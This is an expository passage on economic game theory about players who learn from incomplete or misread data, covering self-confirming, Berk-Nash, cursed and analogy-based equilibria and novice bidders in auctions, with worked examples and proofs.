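As far as the partners in the example know, the arbitrator could do anything. Dekel and colleagues propose a stricter concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use their knowledge of one another's payoffs to predict what others would do. Suppose that the arbitrator earns 0 from favouring partner 1, and earns x from favouring partner 2 if partner 1 dissolved the partnership and y if partner 2 did. If x and y are both positive, the arbitrator would always favour partner 2. Both partners can work this out, so partner 2 dissolves the partnership. If both are negative, the arbitrator would always favour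 partner 1, so partner 1 dissolves it.

If x is positive and y is negative, the arbitrator wants to rule against whoever dissolved the partnership but has to guess who it was. Each partner can then expect to be blamed for dissolving it, in which case the partnership survives. The partners can disagree about how the arbitrator would rule even if they know the arbitrator's payoffs, because they can differ about what the arbitrator would infer.

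If players try every action infinitely often wherever play regularly goes, outcomes that aren't Nash outcomes can't persist. Suppose each player experiments with probability 1/t in round t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so players on the path of play never stop experimenting. A player who moves only when somebody else has experimented gets to move and then experiments with probability of about 1/t². The sum of these probabilities is finite, so that player's experiments eventually stop. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, report that very patient players therefore reach a refinement of Nash equilibrium called subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium. Such players learn what happens one step away from the usual path but can stay wrong about what happens two steps away.

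### Missing feedback and misspecification

The camera sale contains both kinds of error. Printing the cheap sales would correct the newcomer's theory about worn cameras, but it would not correct the error of a newcomer who fits a bell curve to the complete record.

Missing feedback sustains a false belief only if the belief discourages the action that would test it. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with two policy mistakes. In one, a peasant can eat their seed corn, which is worth 1 to them, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 unit of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime. War is as likely as peace, so a peasant who plants expects to keep 1.5, and therefore plants. An adviser sees in the records that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. The peasant then eats the seed corn and revenue falls to zero, so following the advice produces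 the evidence against it. This is a version of the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy can break down under another.

The other mistake concerns an agency that sets investment policy for two countries. Each unit of foreign investment yields 3 in total if the country grants the investor a monopoly and 4 if it insists on competition, but the investor's own share is larger under monopoly. Occasionally one government refuses to grant monopolies, and the investor puts everything into the other country. In the agency's records, a country without monopolies therefore gets no investment. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both and each country would be better off, but the agency never tries this, so it never sees evidence against its belief that refusing monopolies drives investment away.

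A misspecified model doesn't need this protection. Nyarko's monopolist goes on charging both prices and still never learns what the high one brings in.

### Correct specification and identification

To compare the equilibrium concepts, one has to define what it means for a player's model to contain the truth. In a game the truth depends on how everybody plays, so Esponda and Pouzo define the property for a given profile. A game is correctly specified given σ if each player has some parameter θ* with

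Q(y | s, x, θ*) = Q(y | s, x, σ)

for every consequence, every signal and every action, whether or not the player takes it. A game is correctly specified without qualification if this holds for every σ.

Several parameters may fit the data equally well, and identification concerns whether they also make the same predictions. A game is weakly identified given σ if all the parameters in each player's best-fit set Θ(σ) predict the same consequences for the actions that the player takes. It is strongly identified if they predict the same consequences for all actions.

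The model of the player who stays out and considers success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 is correctly specified and weakly but not strongly identified. Both parameters correctly predict that staying out pays nothing, but they predict different results from going in. If the player could watch other people go in, the same model would be strongly identified. The model of the urn observer who can't decide between two red balls and two blue ones is not even weakly identified, because the two best compositions predict different frequencies for colours that the observer sees all the time. The overconfident worker's model is strongly identified, since a single θ fits best, but it excludes the truth.

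### Two results and their proofs

Both results rest on the fact that the fit measure K(σ, θ) is zero if θ predicts the true probabilities for every action the player takes, and positive otherwise. This holds because K(σ, θ) gives weight only to the signals and actions that occur.

*If a game is correctly specified and strongly identified given σ, then σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.*

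Under correct specification, every Nash equilibrium σ is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Some parameter θ* makes the true predictions, so K(σ, θ*) is zero. No parameter can fit better, so θ* belongs to Θ(σ), and the player may put all their weight on it. The player's strategy is a best response to the truth and therefore to this belief. This half of the argument doesn't use identification.

Now let σ be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. As before, θ* belongs to Θ(σ). By strong identification, every other parameter in Θ(σ) makes the same predictions as θ* for all actions. The player's belief puts weight only on parameters in Θ(σ), so its predictions are correct for all actions, whatever the weights. The player's strategy is a best response to this belief and therefore to the truth, so σ is a Nash equilibrium.

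*If a game is correctly specified given σ and σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, then σ is self-confirming.*

Because K(σ, θ*) is zero, every parameter in Θ(σ) also has a K of zero. Each of them therefore predicts the true probabilities for the actions that the player takes, and so does any weighted average of them. The player's belief agrees with everything they observe, and their strategy is a best response to that belief, which are the two conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium. The parameters may still disagree about untried actions, so σ need not be a Nash equilibrium.

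The converse of the second result fails for a fixed game. Suppose that the player who can stay out or go in considers only success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55 possible, and the true probability is 0.6. Going in has a positive expected payoff at both values, so staying out isn't a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It is still self-confirming, because under that definition the player may believe the probability is 0.1. In general, a player's model may rule out beliefs about untried actions that self-confirming equilibrium allows.

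A weaker converse does hold. For every self-confirming equilibrium, there is a correctly specified game in which it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In the example, adding 0.1 to the player's model is enough.

### When the model excludes the truth

If a player's model is misspecified, the best-fitting parameter may contradict the data, and both results can fail, as Nyarko's monopolist shows. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium the monopolist charges both prices, so a self-confirming belief would have to be right about demand at both. A monopolist with such a belief would never charge the high price, so the equilibrium is neither Nash nor self-confirming.

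Always charging the low price, on the other hand, is the best policy, so in a game with one player it is both a Nash equilibrium and self-confirming. But it isn't a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would have a = 40 and b = 3. This line gives the correct average sales of 34 at the low price, but it predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist would switch.

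A misspecified model can still lead to a self-confirming or Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium the overconfident worker predicts their average output exactly, so K is zero even though the model is wrong about every other level of effort. This equilibrium is self-confirming by Esponda and Pouzo's definition, but it isn't Nash because the worker would do better with more effort. The taxpayer who fits a straight line misreads the tax bills but still chooses the best effort, so their choice is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the matcher who rules out low frequencies of Heads neither predicts correctly nor chooses the best action, since Tails comes up every time and showing Heads always loses.

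### A government that ignores surprise inflation

A model can also look misspecified and not be. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from the economist Thomas Sargent, a government chooses monetary policy x and the public forecasts inflation. Actual inflation e equals x plus a random shock. Unemployment U depends on how far inflation exceeds the public's forecast f:

U = u* − λ(e − f) + noise

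Here u* is the unemployment rate when inflation brings no surprise, and λ is between 0 and 1. The government dislikes both unemployment and inflation and wants to minimise the average of U² + e². It doesn't realise that only surprise inflation matters. It believes that

U = θ₁ − θ₂e + noise

and estimates θ₁ and θ₂ from the records. The forecast f is missing from this equation, and the public's forecasts are correct, so the omission seems serious. But the true equation can be rearranged:

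U = (u* + λf) − λe + noise

For any fixed forecast f, this is a straight line in e. The government's model matches it exactly when θ₁ = u* + λf and θ₂ = λ, so the model contains the truth whatever the public expects. The shocks make inflation vary, so the slope can be estimated from the data and only one pair of parameters fits. The game is correctly specified and strongly identified, so its Berk-Nash equilibria are its Nash equilibria.

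For example, let u* be 6% and λ be 0.5. A government that understands surprise inflation takes f as given and chooses x = λ(u* + λf − λx). The public's forecast is correct, so f = x and x = λu* = 3%. The government with the wrong theory observes the same economy and estimates θ₁ = 7.5 and θ₂ = 0.5. It then minimises (7.5 − 0.5x)² + x², which also gives 3%. Both governments think that cutting inflation to zero would raise unemployment to 7.5%, and both are right as long as the public keeps expecting 3%.

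They disagree only about what would happen if the public's inflation forecast changed. If the public believed a lasting promise of zero inflation, unemployment would stay at 6%, which would be better than 6% unemployment with 3% inflation. The government with the wrong theory can't see this, but the disagreement doesn't affect its policy, because in a Nash equilibrium each side takes the other's behaviour as given.

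The exact fit also depends on the public's forecast staying constant. Suppose the records covered many periods with different policies, all of which the public had foreseen, and policy varied as much as the inflation shocks. With independent shocks, the government would estimate a slope of 0.25 instead of the true 0.5, because the public had expected half the variation in inflation, and that half had no effect on unemployment.

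### What beliefs must match

The table also includes two concepts in which players have a simplified view of their opponents' behaviour. In analogy-based expectation equilibrium, players group situations into classes and respond to the opponents' average behaviour in each class. In fully cursed equilibrium, each player, given their own information, treats the other players' actions as unrelated to those players' private information.

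| Concept | What beliefs must match | Can observed play contradict the beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The true probabilities of consequences for all actions | No |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | The true probabilities for the actions that the player takes | No |
| Rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium | The observed path of play, and what the player can deduce from others' payoffs | No |
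| Berk-Nash equilibrium | The distributions in the player's own model that best fit the observed data | Yes, if the model is misspecified |
| Analogy-based expectation equilibrium | The opponents' average behaviour in each class of situations | Yes, if their behaviour varies within a class |
| Fully cursed equilibrium | The opponents' average behaviour, given the player's own information | Yes, if their actions reflect what they privately know |

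## Coarse models of opponents: cursed, analogy-based and Bayesian-network equilibrium

In fully cursed and analogy-based expectation equilibrium, players know how often their opponents take each action but misjudge when they take it. Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2026 chapter that the definition of each equilibrium assumes one particular mistake instead of deriving it from data and a learning rule. But a player with a suitable wrong model would learn to make the same mistakes.

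### Cursed players

If opponents have private information, their actions reveal some of it. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models players who underestimate how much. In one example, a used car is for sale at a fixed price of $1,000. Half of such cars are lemons, worth nothing, and the others are worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which kind it is. The two say simultaneously whether they want to trade. Owners of lemons say yes and owners of good cars say no. A buyer who knows that half of all sellers say yes, but sees no connection with the quality of the car, values it at $1,500. The buyer therefore says yes, and gets a lemon whenever the seller agrees.

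Let σ(a | t) be the probability that the opponents take action a when their private information is t, and let σ̄(a) be the average of these probabilities over t, given what the player knows. In a cursed equilibrium, each player best-responds to the belief that the probability is

χ σ̄(a) + (1 − χ) σ(a | t)

The number χ, between 0 and 1, measures how cursed the players are. At χ = 0 the belief is correct and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. At χ = 1 the players are fully cursed and see no link between actions and information, and in between they are partially cursed. Whatever χ is, players are right about how often each action occurs overall. In the car example, the buyer thinks the car on offer is good with probability χ/2, values it at 1,500χ dollars, and says yes if χ is above two thirds.

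Eyster and Rabin prove that every finite game has a cursed equilibrium for every χ by modelling the players' mistake in the payoffs instead of the beliefs. They replace each player's payoff with a weighted average that puts weight 1 − χ on the true payoff and weight χ on the payoff averaged over everything the opponents might know. A Nash equilibrium of this altered game is a cursed equilibrium of the original.

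The mistake is harmless if the opponents' information would tell a player nothing about their own payoffs. The newcomer at the camera sale, for example, could be fully cursed and still bid correctly. The mistake matters in auctions of something worth the same to everyone, such as an oil field. Bidders who don't realise that rivals bid low because they have bad news tend to overpay when they win, which economists call the winner's curse. In *Auction design with data-driven misspecifications* (Jehiel and Mierendorff, 2024), the novices in data-driven equilibrium make the opposite mistake, reading information about their own value into rival bids that contain none.

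Eyster and Rabin suggest informally how people might become fully cursed. New players see the actions of many earlier players, but not what those players knew or earned, and they don't think through anybody's incentives. In many auctions, for example, bidders can look up past bids but not the information behind them. Eyster and Rabin doubt that a similar story would produce partially cursed players, and justify the concept mainly by how well it fits experimental data. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the concept to games with several stages.

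### Analogy classes

Jehiel (2005), in *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, started from a different difficulty, which is that there may be too many situations to learn about one by one. In his concept, players know only the opponents' overall behaviour in each class of situations and best-respond as if the opponents behaved that way in every situation in the class. In equilibrium, the expectation for each class must be correct on average:

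β(a | class) = Σ P(ω) σ(a | ω) / Σ P(ω)

Both sums run over the situations ω in the class. P(ω) is how often ω arises, and σ(a | ω) is how often the opponent takes action a in ω. If every situation has its own class, expectations are correct and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) uses a pair of mirror-image games, which can be illustrated with two street vendors. Each day, each vendor chooses the north or south end of a street. A vendor who is alone at either end earns 3. On market days, which are half of all days, sharing the north end pays each vendor 2 and sharing the south end pays nothing. On match days, the payoffs from sharing are reversed. Both vendors know what kind of day it is, but each puts all days into one class and knows only how often the other chooses the north end overall, which is half the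 time.

On a market day, each vendor expects to earn (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 by going north and (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 by going south, so both go north. On match days, both go south for the same reason. Each vendor is then at the north end on half of all days, as the other expects. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either vendor could earn 3 instead of 2 on any day by going to the other end. It also isn't a Nash equilibrium between vendors who don't know what kind of day it is, because they would have to behave the same way every day.

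Frequent situations dominate the average for their class. Suppose nine days in ten are market days. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both vendors go north on five market days in six and south on every match day, so each is at the north end on 0.9 × 5/6 = 75% of all days. At that frequency, the two ends look equally good on market days. On match days, each vendor expects the rival to be at the north end with probability 75%, although the rival always goes south.

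Jehiel first applied the concept to games such as the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game or pass, and the amount at stake grows with each pass. A player who expects the opponent to stop at the next turn should stop now, so by backward reasoning from the last turn, the first player should stop at once. But a player who puts all the opponent's turns in one class sees that the opponent mostly passes, so both may pass for a long time.

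Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, extended analogy-based expectation equilibrium to games with private information and showed that players may bet against each other even though one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-confirming equilibrium rules out such bets if players see their own results. Analogy-based expectations have to match only the opponents' average behaviour, and a player whose expectations do so can still lose money.

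Players who know only an average could also hold other beliefs that agree with it. Suppose an opponent can take some money or pass, and after a pass faces the same choice once more. The records show that the opponent passes in 60% of all decisions. Players could believe that the opponent passes 60% of the time at both turns, or two thirds of the time at the first turn and half the time at the second. Under the second belief, 300 games would produce 200 passes at the first turn and 100 at the second, which is 300 passes in 500 decisions, or 60%. Jehiel defends the first belief as simpler, since it needs only one number and is easy to check against the records. The principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most evenly spread probabilities, would select the second, because it makes all three ways for the game to end equally likely.

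### Independence as a wrong model

If players see only averages, an analogy-based belief agrees with everything they observe. The equilibrium is then one of the self-confirming equilibria, selected for its simplicity. But Esponda and Pouzo proved in 2016 that, in simultaneous-move games, the same behaviour can occur even when players see everything.

They assume that after each round every player sees the state and what the others did. Each player's model contains every distribution in which, within each analogy class, the others' actions are independent of the state. *The Berk-Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly its analogy-based expectation equilibria.*

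The proof relies on the logarithm in the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A player with signal s thinks that the probability of state ω together with actions a is q(ω | s) × r(a | class of ω). The player's data decide what q and r should be. The best fit maximises the expected logarithm of this product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the two factors separate:

Σ P(ω) log q(ω | s) + Σ P(class) β(a | class) log r(a | class)

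The first sum runs over states, where s is the player's signal in each state, and the second runs over classes and actions. For any true probabilities p, a sum of the form Σ p log r is largest when r equals p. The best fit therefore uses the true probabilities of the states given the signal, and sets r equal to β, the others' average behaviour in each class. Analogy-based equilibrium prescribes the same belief, and both concepts require a best response to it, so their equilibria coincide.

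Fully cursed equilibrium is the special case of analogy-based equilibrium in which each class contains exactly the situations that the player can't tell apart when choosing. *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Miettinen, 2009) showed that partially cursed equilibrium also corresponds to a particular analogy-based equilibrium.

The two street vendors could therefore keep complete diaries of days and positions and still choose the same end every day, as long as each is sure that the other's position has nothing to do with the kind of day. Better records would not help them, though they would help vendors who have seen only averages.

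### One trade, four buyers

Esponda and Pouzo use a trade between a buyer and a seller to compare several of these mistakes. In a simple version, the item is worth A to the seller, where A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It is worth A + 1/4 to the buyer, so every trade would create a gain. The buyer names a price x without knowing A, and the seller accepts if A is at most x. Only sellers with poor items accept low prices, which economists call adverse selection.

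At a price of x, a share x of sellers accept, so the buyer pays x² on average per seller approached. As the price rises, this average payment increases at a rate of 2x per unit increase in the share of sellers who accept. The best price is therefore the one at which 2x equals the value the buyer places on the additional items. The four buyers differ only in that value.

*Correct beliefs.* The additional sellers have A just above x, so their items are worth x + 1/4 to the buyer. Setting 2x = x + 1/4 gives a price of 1/4. The items bought are worth 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 on average, so the buyer gains an average of 1/8 on each purchase. A quarter of the sellers accept, so the gain is 1/32 per seller approached.

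A *fully cursed* buyer sees the seller's ask, A, and the item's value after every round, whether or not they trade. They learn correctly that a seller accepts x with probability x and that items are worth 3/4 on average, but they treat acceptance and value as unrelated. They therefore value any additional item at 3/4, set the marginal cost 2x equal to that, and offer 3/8. They expect to make 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 per seller, but items bought at that price are worth only 7/16 on average, so the true profit is 3/8 × 1/16 = 3/128. A partially cursed buyer with χ = 1/2 would offer 1/3.

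Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, proposed behavioural equilibrium, in which naive players also ignore what others' actions reveal. In this trade, the naive buyer sees all asks but learns an item's value only after buying it. If their usual price is x*, the items they buy are worth x*/2 + 1/4 on average, and they assume this average would hold at any other price. The price is steady when 2x = x/2 + 1/4, so x = 1/6. A buyer who started at 3/8 would next offer 0.219, then 0.180, then 0.170, passing the best price on the way down. The buyer is wrong about the profit at other prices, but correctly expects the final profit of 1/36 per seller because they know the average value of what they buy.

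*Two analogy classes.* This buyer has the same full records as the fully cursed one, but sorts items into a poorer and a better half and treats asks and values as unrelated within each half. At prices up to 1/2, only owners of items in the poorer half sell, and items in that half are worth 1/2 to the buyer on average. The buyer therefore expects a profit of x(1/2 − x) per seller at price x, which is highest at x = 1/4. The expected profit there is 1/16 per seller, twice the true profit. The buyer expects a loss at any price above 1/2.

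| Buyer | Data after each round | Link that the buyer leaves out | Price | Expected profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | Enough to learn the truth | None | 1/4 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Fully cursed | Ask and value, even without a trade | Between ask and value | 3/8 | 0.141 | 0.023 |
| Naive behavioural | Ask always, value only after a trade | Between ask and value | 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
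| Two analogy classes | Ask and value, even without a trade | Between ask and value within each half | 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.031 |

The buyer with two classes finds the correct price by coincidence. They value any additional item at the average of the poorer half, which is right only for the seller with A = 1/4, and the correct price happens to be 1/4 too. If items were worth A + g to the buyer, the correct price would be g and this buyer would offer 1/8 + g/2, which equals g only at g = 1/4. When g is 0.1, the buyer offers 0.175 instead of 0.1 and makes less than half of the possible profit.

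The fully cursed buyer and the naive buyer both wrongly believe that ask and value are unrelated, but the cursed buyer buys too much and the naive buyer too little. The naive buyer estimates the average value from the items they buy, and their low price brings in poor items. Esponda's main result, contrary to the earlier literature, is that naivety makes adverse selection worse, and here it reduces the share of sellers who trade from 1/4 to 1/6. A fully cursed buyer can also offer too little. When g is 3/4, they offer 5/8 although the correct price is 3/4, because they don't realise that a higher price would bring in better items.

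*Paying attention to payoffs in analogy-based learning* (2012) links naive behavioural equilibrium to a version of analogy-based learning in which players also learn from their own payoffs. The two match if the players start with an incorrect prior.

In this simple version of the trade, the value always exceeds the ask by exactly 1/4, and anyone who compared the two columns of the records would see this. The mistakes are easier to believe if value also depends on chance. If items are worth A + 1/4 on average, the first three buyers choose the same prices as before.

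### Models in the form of causal graphs

The buyers all leave out a link between two variables. In 2016 the economist Ran Spiegler generalised this to any number of variables by describing a player's model as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects that never run in a circle. Computer scientists call such a model a Bayesian network. The player has complete long-run data on all the variables but uses them only to estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes in the graph. Multiplying these estimates gives the player's belief:

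p(x₁, …, xₙ | graph) = p(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

Each factor on the right is a true conditional frequency. Because the logarithm splits the product into separate sums, as in the proof above, this belief is the best fit among all distributions that respect the graph. The fully cursed buyer's graph has no arrow between value and ask. The graph of the buyer with two classes has arrows from value to class and from class to ask.

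Spiegler gives an example of a person deciding whether to diet. The person is in good health half the time, whether or not they diet. A chemical in the blood is at an abnormal level only when the person is in poor health and isn't dieting. So health and diet both affect the chemical, but the person believes that diet affects the chemical and the chemical affects health. The person dislikes dieting as much as they would dislike losing a one-third chance of good health.

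If the person never diets, a normal level always goes with good health. Dieting guarantees a normal level, so it seems to raise the chance of good health from 1/2 to 1, and the person starts to diet. If they diet nearly all the time, the level is almost always normal, even when their health is poor. A normal level then goes with good health only about half the time, so the apparent benefit of dieting falls from 1/2 to about 1/4, and they stop.

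In equilibrium, the person diets half the time. Two thirds of normal readings then go with good health, so the person believes that dieting raises the chance of good health from 1/3 to 2/3, which leaves them exactly indifferent between dieting and not dieting. In fact, the chance of good health is 1/2 either way. The person has the data to compare health with and without dieting but sees no need to, since in their graph dieting affects health only through the chemical.

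### Evidence from the laboratory

Eyster and Rabin test cursed equilibrium against several experiments, including one on company takeovers that resembles the trade above. A firm is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to its owners, who know the amount, and 1.5 times as much to a raider, who doesn't. The raider offers b, and the owners accept if b exceeds the firm's value to them. Firms bought at b are worth b/2 on average to their owners and 0.75b to the raider, so every positive offer loses money on average and the best offer is zero. A fully cursed raider values the average firm on sale at 0.75 and offers half of that, 3/8.

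In the original experiment by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, most offers were between 0.5, the average value to the owners, and 0.75, the average value to the raider. Cursedness explains why people make positive offers, but even fully cursed people would offer less than 0.5. A simple rule of naming a price between the two averages would explain the offers better.

Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll had subjects play the takeover game 20 times and showed them their payoffs after each round. The average offer fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. This also counts against naive behavioural equilibrium, at least over 20 rounds. Firms bought at 0.57 are worth about 0.43 to the raider on average, and a naive raider who estimated values from their own purchases would cut their offer to about 0.21 and then keep lowering it towards zero. But one purchase in three makes a profit at any of these prices,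 so subjects could easily have mistaken a losing strategy for bad luck.

Across the experiments that Eyster and Rabin analysed, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than Nash equilibrium, with one exception in a jury-voting experiment. This support is broad, but an extra parameter helps any theory fit. Eyster and Rabin estimate different values for different experiments and say that a proper test would check whether one value per person explains that person's choices across games. They also find that players become less cursed with experience.

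They consider two rival explanations. People may be overconfident and put too much weight on their own information, but this can't explain why buyers with no information, like those in the car and takeover examples, pay too much. People may also make random errors, with errors that lose more money being less common, as in the older concept of quantal response equilibrium. Random errors would produce some positive offers in the takeover game, since nobody can offer less than zero, but small offers would then be the most common because they lose the least. Eyster and Rabin regard random errors as an addition to cursedness rather than a substitute for it.

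Cursed equilibrium also implies that a fully cursed raider would make a positive offer even if everybody knew that the firm was worth less to the raider than to its owners. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 1.5, for example, the offer would be 0.2. The concept's inventors find this implication somewhat unlikely.

Two later experiments varied or controlled the feedback that subjects received. In one, published by Steffen Huck, Philippe Jehiel and Tom Rutter in 2011, subjects played several games, and some were told only how their opponents had behaved across all the games together. These subjects' behaviour settled at the analogy-based equilibrium. Others were told how their opponents had behaved in each game separately, and their behaviour was closer to either Nash or analogy-based equilibrium, depending on how accessible this information was. So people may pool data even when they don't have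 to, if keeping the games apart takes effort.

Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa published an experiment in 2018 on people who learn from samples that their own choices have selected. The subjects had all the data they needed to correct for the selection, but almost none did. Their choices followed simple rules that led to a steady state.

### Where the classes come from

Eyster and Rabin note that the predictions of analogy-based equilibrium depend crucially on the classes, which the analyst chooses. In the trade, the buyer offers 1/4 when the two classes are equal. If the lower class contains only the poorest quarter of items, the buyer offers 7/16, because a higher price now seems to bring in items from a class whose average value is 7/8. An analyst who can choose the boundary freely can explain a wide range of prices. Eyster and Rabin don't consider this a very strong objection, since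 economists also use their judgement to specify what players know and want.

In his 2026 chapter, Jehiel gives three interpretations of the classes, and the objection matters more for some than for others. If players receive records that somebody else has already pooled, the classes are part of the environment, and the analyst can find them in the records. Classes may also reflect which features of a situation people notice, which psychologists can study. Finally, players may have detailed records and pool them on purpose to make learning easier, in which case the analyst needs a theory of how they pool them.

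Jehiel and Weber (2025), in *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, offer such a theory for players who face many different games. Each player can use only a fixed number of classes and forms them to predict the opponent's behaviour as accurately as possible. A game belongs in the class whose average behaviour is closest to what the opponent does in that game. This resembles statistical clustering, except that the classes affect how people play, and this can change which classes fit best.

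In some environments, no set of classes survives this process. An earlier draft, *Calibrated Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (2023), has an example in which 45% of workers always work hard, 45% never do, and 10% work hard only if they think the employer is likely enough to check on them. The employer can tell the three types apart but can remember only two classes, and checks on a class if more than half of its members are likely to slack.

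If the employer groups the 10% with the hard workers, nobody checks on them, so they slack and belong with the slackers. If the employer groups them with the slackers, they expect checks, so they work and belong with the hard workers. So in the steady state, some employers group the 10% with the hard workers and others group them with the slackers, although all employers have the same records. The 10% slack about half the time. Jehiel and Weber suggest that this may help explain why people judge the effort of minority groups so differently. They prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many games and actions and players in the same role may use different classes.

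In other environments, many sets of classes sustain themselves because players want to move in the same direction as their opponents, like competing firms that raise prices when their rivals do. Players who expect the same behaviour in two games then act more alike in both, which justifies treating the games as one class. When players want to move in the opposite direction, as firms do when they choose how much to produce, grouping games together makes behaviour in them differ more. The theory therefore removes some of the analyst's freedom, but the analyst still chooses the number of classes and, in games of the first kind, has much of the choice among them.

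Philippe Jehiel and Erik Mohlin start from the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. Small classes contain few observations, so their averages are unreliable, while large classes mix situations that differ. Players balance these problems by grouping situations that are close by some given measure of distance. Jehiel and Weber note that in their setting, where every game keeps coming up, this approach would put each game in its own class and lead to Nash equilibrium. Players no longer need to pool games once they have enough records to make the averages reliable, whereas a limit on memory remains however long they play.

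## Data-driven equilibrium: novice bidders and public records

The employers in Jehiel and Weber's example pool data because they can remember only two classes. Bidders with perfect memories may have to pool data too, because public auction records often show the bids and, some time later, the object's value, but rarely what each bidder knew when bidding. Jehiel and Mierendorff (2024) define data-driven equilibrium for auctions in which some bidders, the novices, rely on such records.

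### Two caterers and a festival kiosk

Suppose a festival auctions the licence for its only food kiosk and two caterers bid. The kiosk will be worth £1,000 to whoever runs it if it does well, and nothing if it does badly. Its success depends on the crowd, the caterer's menu and luck, so it might do well under one caterer and badly under the other. Before bidding, each caterer receives a signal s, the forecast probability that the kiosk would do well if they ran it.

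The two forecasts tend to be similar because both reflect the crowd. But a caterer's own forecast already allows for the crowd, so they would learn nothing more about their own chances from the rival's forecast. Economists call this an auction with private values. Jehiel and Mierendorff give the example of public contracts, where all bidders face the same difficult project but each has their own costs.

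For every past auction, the records list both bids and what the licence turned out to be worth to each bidder, but not the forecasts.

Novices know what a forecast means, because they can check it against data from outside the auction, such as festivals where their firm ran the kiosk without bidding. They don't know how the two caterers' forecasts are related, or that values are private. Jehiel and Mierendorff suggest thinking of novices as outsiders who apply machine-learning tools to the records.

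### The novice's estimate

To choose a bid, a caterer needs to know how likely each combination of their own value v and the rival's bid b is, given their forecast. This probability always splits into two factors:

P(v, b | s) = P(v | s) × P(b | v, s)

The first factor is the forecast itself, which the novice has right. The second is the probability of the rival's bid, given the caterer's value and forecast. With private values, the value drops out of it and P(b | v, s) = P(b | s). The novice can't estimate P(b | s), because the records contain no forecasts. They do contain values, so the novice uses the frequency of the rival's bids among past auctions with the same value:

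Novice's estimate = P(v | s) × H(b | v)

Here H(b | v) is the recorded distribution of the rival's bids when the bidder's own value was v. The novice therefore assumes that, once the value is fixed, the bidder's forecast is unrelated to the rival's bid, which is false whenever the two bidders' forecasts are correlated.

For example, suppose every forecast between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the two forecasts are identical with probability one half and independent otherwise. Past bidders bid their forecast times £1,000. A caterer with a forecast of 0.7 then faces a rival who bids £700 half the time and anything from nothing to £1,000 the rest of the time. The rival's average bid is £600, whether or not the caterer's kiosk would do well. In the records, however, the rival's average bid was £583 when the bidder's value was £1,000 and £417 when it was zero. The novice concludes that the rival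 will bid £533 on average, and that a high bid suggests the kiosk will do well.

### The definition

Each bidder is rational with probability λ and a novice otherwise, whatever their signal. A strategy profile has a bidding rule for each kind. It is a data-driven equilibrium if it meets three conditions for every signal s:

- The rational bid maximises expected payoff under the true distribution of the rival's bids given s, which depends on the share λ of rational bidders.
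- The novice's bid maximises expected payoff under the novice's estimate.
- The distribution H(b | v) in that estimate is the one that the profile itself generates.

The third condition makes the profile a steady state. Rational bidders take part repeatedly, and Jehiel and Mierendorff prefer to think of them as having found the best bid through experience, without necessarily understanding why it is best. Novices bid once, and their bids go into the records that the next novices use. The records are so long that estimation error can be ignored.

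With more than two possible values, the signal is a list of probabilities, one for each value, and the definition is the same.

### Bids in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid. Raising a bid slightly above b changes the outcome only if the rival bids about b, in which case the bidder wins and pays about b. The bidder therefore gains by raising the bid until b equals the expected value of the licence, given the forecast and a rival bid of b.

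The rival's bid is irrelevant to that value, so a rational bidder's best bid is the forecast itself. A caterer with a forecast of 0.7 should bid 0.70, or £700, whatever the rival does.

The novice, however, updates on the rival's bid. If h(b | 1) and h(b | 0) measure how common a rival bid of b is in the records when the bidder's value was 1 and when it was 0 (in thousands of pounds), the novice's bid solves

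b / (1 − b) = s / (1 − s) × h(b | 1) / h(b | 0)

The left-hand side is the odds of success that would justify a bid of b. The right-hand side is the odds from the forecast, multiplied by what the novice thinks the rival's bid adds.

Suppose that everyone is a novice and that half of all pairs of forecasts are identical, as above. A rival who makes the same bid as a novice with a forecast of 0.7 must also have a forecast of 0.7. Bidders who faced such a rival had a forecast of 0.7 half the time and an average forecast of 0.5 otherwise, so their forecasts averaged 0.6. In the records, these bidders' values were therefore £1,000 in 60% of cases, compared with 50% across all auctions, which gives odds of 3 to 2. The novice multiplies these by the odds of 7 to 3 from their own forecast, gets 7 to 2, and bids 7/9, or about 0.78.

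*Among rational bidders.* If nearly everyone else is rational, a rival who bids b has a forecast of b. Bidders who faced such a rival succeeded with probability b/2 + 1/4, so the novice's bid solves

b / (1 − b) = 7/3 × (b/2 + 1/4) / (3/4 − b/2)

This simplifies to 8b² + 2b − 7 = 0, and the solution is about 0.82.

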